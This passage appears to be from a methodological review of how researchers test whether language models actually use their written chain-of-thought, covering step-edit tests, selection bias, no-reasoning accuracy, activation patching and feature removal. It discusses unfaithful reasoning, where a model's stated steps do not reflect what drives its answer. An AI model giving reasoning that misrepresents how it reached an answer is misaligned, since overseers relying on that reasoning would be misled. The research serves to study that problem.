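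The kind of edit can matter a lot on a particular task, even though in a regression on 28,584 of Gemma's continuations it accounted for only 0.8% of the explained variation, compared with 98.8% for difficulty. On multistep arithmetic, changing the kind of edit made a difference of 45.9 percentage points. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical edits had slightly less effect than false statements. A wrong number seems to matter most when the model has to calculate with it.

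The most convincing evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same format and the same kinds of edit. Gemma carried the error through in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases, where its accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of college mathematics cases, where its accuracy was 36%. The subjects also differ in other ways, such as how much calculation they require, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of difficulty.

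### Telling bypass from correction

Whether a continuation is a bypass or a correction often depends on exactly how the terms are defined. In one of Gemma's chains, the edited step gave the value of "not(True)" as true. The model then evaluated "not(True) and False" as "False and False", using the right value without commenting on the wrong one. Two human annotators called this a bypass, but under the language-model judge's instructions, silent use of a correct value was a correction.

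When Jia and Mu gave the judge four different sets of instructions, the share of bypasses among the 15,336 correct continuations ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The annotators independently labeled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. Their agreed labels matched the published ones on only 76.0%, mostly because they labeled many supposed corrections as bypasses. The bypass figures for MMLU and BBH in the table are therefore probably too low.

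The category of errors carried through is more reliable. The annotators always agreed about which continuations belonged in it, and their labels matched the published ones on 96.2%. But in a sample of 35 BBH continuations published as errors carried through, they reclassified 40% as bypasses, because the scoring program had misread correct answers that were words or letters. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sets, they found errors carried through in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the published labels, and in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The annotators' labels put the three sets in the same order as the published ones, but Gemma's true rate on BBH may be well below 40.9%.

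The logical expression also shows how an edit can fail as a test. "True and False" is false, just like "False and False", so a model that followed the edited step would still have given the correct answer. A tester should work out in advance what answer each edit implies and discard any edit that implies the original answer.

### Bypassing one step or the whole chain

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its reasoning. The GSM8K figure of 94.5% seems to support this, but other evidence shows that models of this size need written steps for such problems. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, including some from the Gemma family. When the researchers prevented written reasoning, the models solved only about a quarter of the GSM8K problems.

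The two findings are compatible because the step-edit test leaves the model with the question, all the earlier steps, and the ability to write any number of new steps. The model may be unable to solve the whole problem at once but easily able to add 5 and 3 again. A bypass in this test therefore shows that the model did not need that particular step to be correct, but not that it could have solved the problem without writing any steps.

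The position of the edit matters for a similar reason. Across all three sets, Gemma carried the error through 33.5% of the time after an early edit and 22.5% after a late one. After a late edit, fewer steps remain that could build on the error, and the chain may already contain most of the solution.

Replacing a whole chain is a more severe test. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with a driving model that writes its reasoning before choosing an action. They kept the camera image the same and replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version. The navigation F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the model clearly relied on the text. But models trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards performed better, which suggests that this reliance did more harm than good.

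A tester can replace the whole chain to see whether the model follows the text at all, and edit single steps to see which parts the model depends on. Neither change shows what the model computes internally; for that, the tester would have to change its activations.

### Keeping only questions answered correctly

Jia and Mu edited only chains that had led to a correct answer. This makes errors easy to recognise, because a right answer turns into a wrong one, but it excludes 42% of BBH questions and 14% of GSM8K questions. The remaining questions are the ones the model found easier, and easier questions produce more bypasses. The published figures therefore probably understate how much Gemma depends on its steps across all questions, especially on BBH.

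Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection can matter. They generated arithmetic tasks with several linked operations, so that a program could calculate the correct answer before and after any edit. Each model solved the original task, then a version in which one line gave a new intermediate value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)". The researchers checked whether the model's second answer matched the new correct one.

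The study edited the task rather than a chain the model had written, and the model solved the edited task from the beginning, so the results do not show whether a model relies on its own text. They show how discarding the cases with wrong first answers affects a score. For GLM-5.3, the 1,000 cases divided as follows.

| | Followed the edit | Did not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
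| First answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All cases | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Over all the cases, the model followed the edit 50.7% of the time. Among those with a correct first answer, the figure was 299 out of 515, or 58.1%. If C is 1 for a correct first answer and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 when the model follows the edit and 0 otherwise, the difference is always

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

Here the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The selection makes no difference if following the edit is unrelated to getting the first answer right, or if the model gets every first answer right.

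Selection also raised the scores of the other three models that made mistakes, by 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, but only the 6.0-point difference was statistically significant, and only barely. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the cause of the rest has not been established. Pan and Pan counted missing answers as failures to follow the edit, and the gaps were smaller when they excluded those answers.

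Selecting easier cases can raise the score on one test and lower it on another. It raises the score on Pan and Pan's test, which requires the model to solve the edited task correctly. It probably lowers the score on Jia and Mu's test, which counts errors that the model fails to overcome.

A measure of faithfulness validated only on chains with correct answers may also fail on chains with wrong ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human judgments of whether chains were faithful. Of the unfaithful chains, 69% had led to wrong answers. When the answers were correct, the measures rated an unfaithful chain as less faithful than a faithful one 63% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the answers were wrong, none was detectably better than chance. A language model judge did better, but its figure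 also fell, from 83.0% to 67.9%.

Pan and Pan recommend using every case where the tester can work out the right response to the edit. They also include a harmless edit, which changes the task but not its answer. They use this edit to check the tasks and do not report separate results for each model.

Both ideas would suit a model's own chains. If the edited step gives 7 apples instead of 3, the implied total is 12, and a tester can look for that total whether the model's first answer was right or wrong. The tester could also change "5 + 3 = 8" to "3 + 5 = 8", cut the chain at the same place and let the model continue. The rate at which answers change after this harmless edit would provide a baseline, as paraphrasing does in a swap test.

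### How well frontier models answer without written reasoning

A model can skip its whole chain of thought only if it can answer without one. Testers usually measure this by asking for the answer alone, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had nothing in place to prevent this. When they told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers about a third of the time.

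Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting answers without written reasoning from Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. In one, they merely asked for the final answer, and the model still gave long replies to 79% of 398 problems from MATH-500. In the other, they began the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens. A chain of thought improved accuracy by only 2.7 points over the first method, but by 16.0 points over the second. A tester who relied on the request alone would greatly overestimate how often the model could do without its chain of thought.

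On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen4-Max's forced answers were only 6.1 points less accurate than its answers with a chain, whereas the smaller open models failed on most such problems without one. Qwen4-Max could therefore bypass its chain on most school mathematics problems. The forced method is also imperfect, because starting a reply and cutting it short can disturb some models. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. A tester can get a direct answer from them only by asking for one or by starting the reply, which some models' interfaces do not allow.

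In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues measured how well models answer questions without a chain of thought. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, using prompts and restricted output formats to prevent reasoning before the answer. They estimated how long each question would take a person, then found the duration at which each model was right half the time. This duration has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

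Questions that once required written steps may stop being a useful test of whether a model relies on its chain of thought. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy without any written steps or filler. A chain of thought for such a multiplication could be correct in every line and still be unnecessary. But even the strongest models need to write out their reasoning for many problems. Since GPT-4, the length of task that models can complete with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast as the length they can complete without it.

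A model that can answer without its chain may still rely on it. Latcinnik and Berant's strong classifier came to rely on generated text during training, although the same kind of model was just as accurate without it. A tester should therefore measure forced accuracy on the questions the system will face, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. The tester can then run the step-edit test separately on the questions the model can answer unaided and on those it cannot. If errors often carry through to the answer in the first group, the model is following its text even where it doesn't need to.

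## Testing use inside the model

An edited step can change a model's answer even if the model never used the original step. If the new step contradicts the question, the model may recompute and give an answer that differs from both its original answer and the one the edited step implies. Joint models usually give the answer before the rationale, and the rationale is never part of the input, so a tester cannot remove or swap it.

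In both cases the tester has to look inside the network. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Every layer updates these numbers using information from other tokens. The tester can record, disturb or overwrite them without changing the text.

### Two tests for joint models

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the answer and the rationale of a joint model are connected at all. They trained T5 to write an answer followed by a rationale, then added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer fell apart at a much lower noise level than the rationale, or the reverse, the two would probably come from separate processes. To measure the quality of the rationales, they used two other classifiers:

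quality = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone.

Without noise, T5 answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." At a noise variance of 10, it gave the same answer but explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun." At 20, it no longer gave an answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger." The pattern was the same across all of CoS-E 1.0. Accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Quality rose slightly at higher variances, probably because the classifier used to measure it began to ignore rationales that had become nonsense.

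The second test concerns which input words matter. If l is the score of an output token and x_i represents input word i, the word's importance is the size of the gradient,

‖∂l / ∂x_i‖₁,

added up over the tokens of the answer or of the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to the answer, retrained the model and measured its rationales. They then did the reverse, removing the words that mattered most to the rationale and measuring accuracy. On e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, each kind of removal did more damage than removing random words.

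A faithful rationale should pass both tests. If the word "friends" determined the answer but had no influence on the rationale, the rationale could not be describing how the model decided. But two unrelated models, one that only answers and one that only explains, could also pass, because heavy noise would make the question unreadable to both, and both would probably need the words "hamburger" and "friends". The second test also measures retrained models rather than the original.

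### Copying activations from one run to another

Random noise is an imprecise way to remove information. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared it with replacing a few words, on a task where Gemma 2 2B had to pick the illogical one of two statements. Replacing the words made the model switch to preferring the other answer, as it should. Noise left the two answers about equally probable, which suggests that it had damaged the model's ability to do the task instead of removing one piece of information.

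A more precise method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The tester runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations at a chosen layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", those activations carry information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch doesn't change other properties, such as language and grammar.

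Copying activations from an intact run into a damaged one shows whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying them from a damaged run into an intact one shows whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that networks sometimes have backup components that take over when a tester disrupts the usual one. A patch that does not change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not normally use those activations.

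Yeo and colleagues applied patching to explanations written after the answer. They changed words in a question so that its answer changed, then restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time. For each patch, they recorded how much of the probability of the original answer and of the original explanation came back. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two patterns. On CoS-E, it ranged from 13 to 39 out of 100 for six Gemma 2 models. It was higher for chat models than for untuned models of the same size, but the untuned models saw three worked examples and the chat models saw none. The score has the same limit as the tests on T5, because an answer and an explanation can draw on the same parts of a question without either affecting the other.

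### Changing a step without changing its text

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so patching can test whether the model uses it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with facts about invented names, which a model cannot have memorized. A question in their format might supply these facts, among others:

- The tutor of Velmo is Dask.
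- The neighbour of Dask is Prin.
- The neighbour of Torb is Lusk.

When asked for the neighbour of Velmo's tutor, the model should write "Step 1: Dask", "Step 2: Prin" and then the answer, Prin. To test the first step, the researchers would change the first fact so that the tutor is Torb, let the model write "Step 1: Torb", and save its activations at the name. Then, on the original question, they would let the model write "Step 1: Dask" and overwrite the activations at "Dask" with the saved ones, leaving the text unchanged. If the model then answers Lusk, Torb's neighbour, it has used what the activations at that step represent. A model that was merely disrupted by the change would be unlikely to answer Lusk by chance, so this test is stricter than one that counts any change of answer.

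The study used 250 questions, 50 for each length from two to six steps, and two models from the Qwen3 family. The researchers kept only chains with a correct answer in the right format. They also edited the same steps in the text, replacing "Dask" with "Torb" and letting the model continue. The percentages show how often the answer switched to the predicted one.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
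| Usable chains | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Switched after patching | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Switched after text editing | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Switched after patching, two-step questions | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Switched after patching, six-step questions | 75–79% | 29.7% |

The controls for Qwen3-4B support the result. Patching the same activations into random positions produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. Patching the original fact in the question switched 83% of answers, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact itself.

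The results above for Qwen3-4B come from layer 8 of 36. By layer 20, patching no longer had an effect, presumably because information from the step had already passed to later tokens in earlier layers. In the first few layers, activations represent little more than which word is present, so patching there is close to editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose layer 8 partly to avoid this, but patching at layer 8 may still be somewhat like editing the text.

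On matched steps, only text editing switched the answer in 111 cases and only patching did in 14, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model uses its steps, especially on easy questions.

Another explanation is that patching understates the model's use of the step. Editing the text replaces "Dask" at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the seven layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Patches also lose information when the two names have different numbers of tokens. Even patching the original fact switched only 83% of answers, fewer than text editing did. The 88.2% rate is also hard to explain as a reaction to inconsistency, since the model had to reach one particular new answer. It shows that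 the model will follow a step placed in its text, which matters to anyone who plans to correct a model's reasoning by hand.

### When patching finds no effect

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, got a very different result for Qwen3-4B. They replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a prompt without reasoning, and measured the fall D_r in the log probability of the reference answer. They compared it with the fall D_c from patching the same number of random tokens elsewhere. For each layer, the score is

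max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c),

or zero if both falls are tiny. A score of 1 means that only the reasoning tokens mattered. Averaged over layers on StrategyQA, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000.

This result is compatible with the 76.9%. The reasoning consisted of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the model generated, and a model may have learned enough in training to answer a StrategyQA question without them. The study also used only 20 questions per model. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model can process the reasoning in an early layer and store the result at other positions, so patching the reasoning tokens in later layers would show no effect. Qwen3-4B would get a low average by this measure even on the lookup task, where the effect was confined to the first half of the network.

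Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.0555 and Qwen3-8B 0.0014, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820 and the much larger Phi-4 only 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training specifically for reasoning matters more than size. This explanation is tentative because the test used only 20 questions and the two Phi models differ in several ways.

Patching can also reveal influences that don't pass through the stated reasons, which a tester would miss by editing only those reasons. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gave two models a suggestion about whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. The researchers patched activations at the question and at filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks and punctuation. These positions carried 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as the same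 number of random positions.

### Useful information that the model may not use

A model's activations can contain what it needs for the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had models solve GSM8K problems with a chain of thought. They then copied, or "patched", the activations of a single token from the chain into a run in which the model had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with a chain. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. These included nearly 200 problems on which the chain had failed, and the six problems that no patch solved were also ones on which it had failed.

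The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any patch worked, and the researchers tried every token in the chain at about half the layers. At a typical layer, between 18% and 33% of patches worked. When they repeated the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

Many patches also made the model write out its reasoning, although the prompt had told it not to. Outputs with full reasoning were correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for outputs that gave only a final answer. Patches from early in the chain worked better than those from near the end, where the answer usually is. Some patches may therefore have prompted the model to solve the problem again rather than given it the answer. In either case, the experiment shows what an activation can do in a different run, but it does not show whether the original run used that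 activation.

In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could distinguish activations that recovered the answer from those that did not. But information that a probe can read may not affect the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* trained probes to predict whether Gemma would bypass an edited step, correct it or carry the error through, and the best were right about 75% of the time. Pushing the model's activations in the direction the probe had found, in 11,556 continuations, did not reliably change what the model did at any layer or strength. But using eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had carried the error through.

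### Removing shared features

Patching a whole layer replaces many pieces of information at once. A sparse autoencoder separates them by rewriting activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable concept, such as "names of Chinese places".

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied a small set of features from a run with a reasoning prompt into a run without one. This raised the probability of correct answers to GSM8K problems in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. However, the reasoning prompt was three worked examples followed by the problem, so the features did not come from reasoning the model had written.

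Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed features instead. They ran each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the model's own chain of thought in the context, and recorded which features were active at the answer in both runs. They then subtracted these shared features from the activations r of the direct run, which gives r′, and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

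Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′).

Removing the features the two runs shared lowered the probability substantially, usually with the largest drop in the middle to late layers. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. Counting the shared features is a poor substitute for removing them, because cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than cases in general to have an above-median drop. Some of the features that mattered most corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

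Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, but it does not show that the model used its written steps, because the features come from a run that has none. A model that ignored its chain and answered from the question both times would perform the same computation twice, share most of its features between the runs and get a high score. The study also includes only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer, which leaves out every case where the chain changed the answer. The score bears on descriptive faithfulness, because it is better evidence that a chain and a direct answer involve the same concepts than that the answer depends on the text.

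On LogiQA, shared features accounted for 96% of the effect of removing all active features in Qwen3-8B and 90% in Qwen3-1.7B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also found a higher score for the larger of two Qwen3 models, but they measured something different, so neither result confirms the other.

### Why a stronger model can depend more on its steps

In the lookup task, the stronger model depended on its written steps more than the weaker model did, and the weaker model depended on them least when the chains were long. This seems to conflict with the finding in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that models bypass edited steps more often on tasks that are easy for them.

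Part of the difference may come from the scoring. After a patch at the first of six steps, the model has to make five more correct lookups to reach the predicted answer. Suppose a model always takes up the patched name but gets each later lookup right with probability p. For questions with h steps, its average score is

(1 + p + p² + … + p^(h−1)) / h.

If p is 0.83, which would produce about as many correct chains as Qwen3-1.7B wrote, the score falls from 91.5% for two steps to 66.0% for six. If p is 0.97, which roughly fits Qwen3-4B, the score falls only from 98.5% to 92.8%. Mistakes could therefore explain much of the smaller model's decline without any bypass, though probably not all of it. The calculation may also overstate the effect of mistakes, because the study kept only chains that the model had completed correctly. Counting separately how often the answer stayed the same and how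 often it changed to a third answer would help distinguish bypass from error.

*Breaking the Chain* offers more direct evidence that greater ability can either increase or decrease a model's use of its intermediate results. It tested Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, on tasks where a program can compute the answer implied by an edited intermediate result. In RiceChem, the model fills in a list of true-or-false criteria and adds up the marks for a chemistry answer. In CRUXEval, it traces the variables of a short program and states the output. The table shows how often the model's answer matched its own intermediate result and how often it matched the edited one.

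| Qwen3 model | RiceChem, own | RiceChem, edited | CRUXEval, own | CRUXEval, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 4B | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 14B | 82% | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

On RiceChem, larger models generally followed the edits more often. The mark depends on the criteria and their weights, so a model that is better at adding them up will follow the list more closely. On CRUXEval, the largest model was the most consistent with its own trace but followed the edited trace least often. Its input still included the program, so it could trace the code again.

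To check this, the researchers had the models pass the intermediate result to a tool that calculated the answer. The large Qwen models then followed edited traces on CRUXEval much more often, so they had already been able to use the traces but had worked from the code instead. On RiceChem, some small models still made mistakes when copying the criteria into the tool call. A low score can therefore mean that a model didn't need the intermediate step or that it couldn't carry the result into its answer. Greater capability makes the first cause more likely and the second less likely. Because the tool removes much of the opportunity to bypass the step, this test does not show what a model does when it answers by itself.

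The lookup task probably resembles RiceChem more than CRUXEval, at least for long chains. The names are invented, so the models cannot answer from memory, and following six links without writing anything is hard for a small model. Two links may be easy to follow without written steps, though, and because the question stays in view, either model could still return to the facts. Settling this would require knowing how often the models could answer without written steps, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did not report.

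The comparison also uses only two small models from one family and one artificial task. The two models were scored on different questions, since the weaker one contributed fewer than half of its chains. Pan and Pan show that scoring only correct cases can, under some conditions, reverse the ranking of two models. A fairer comparison would use the questions that both models solve and separate the ones each model can answer without writing a chain from the ones it cannot.
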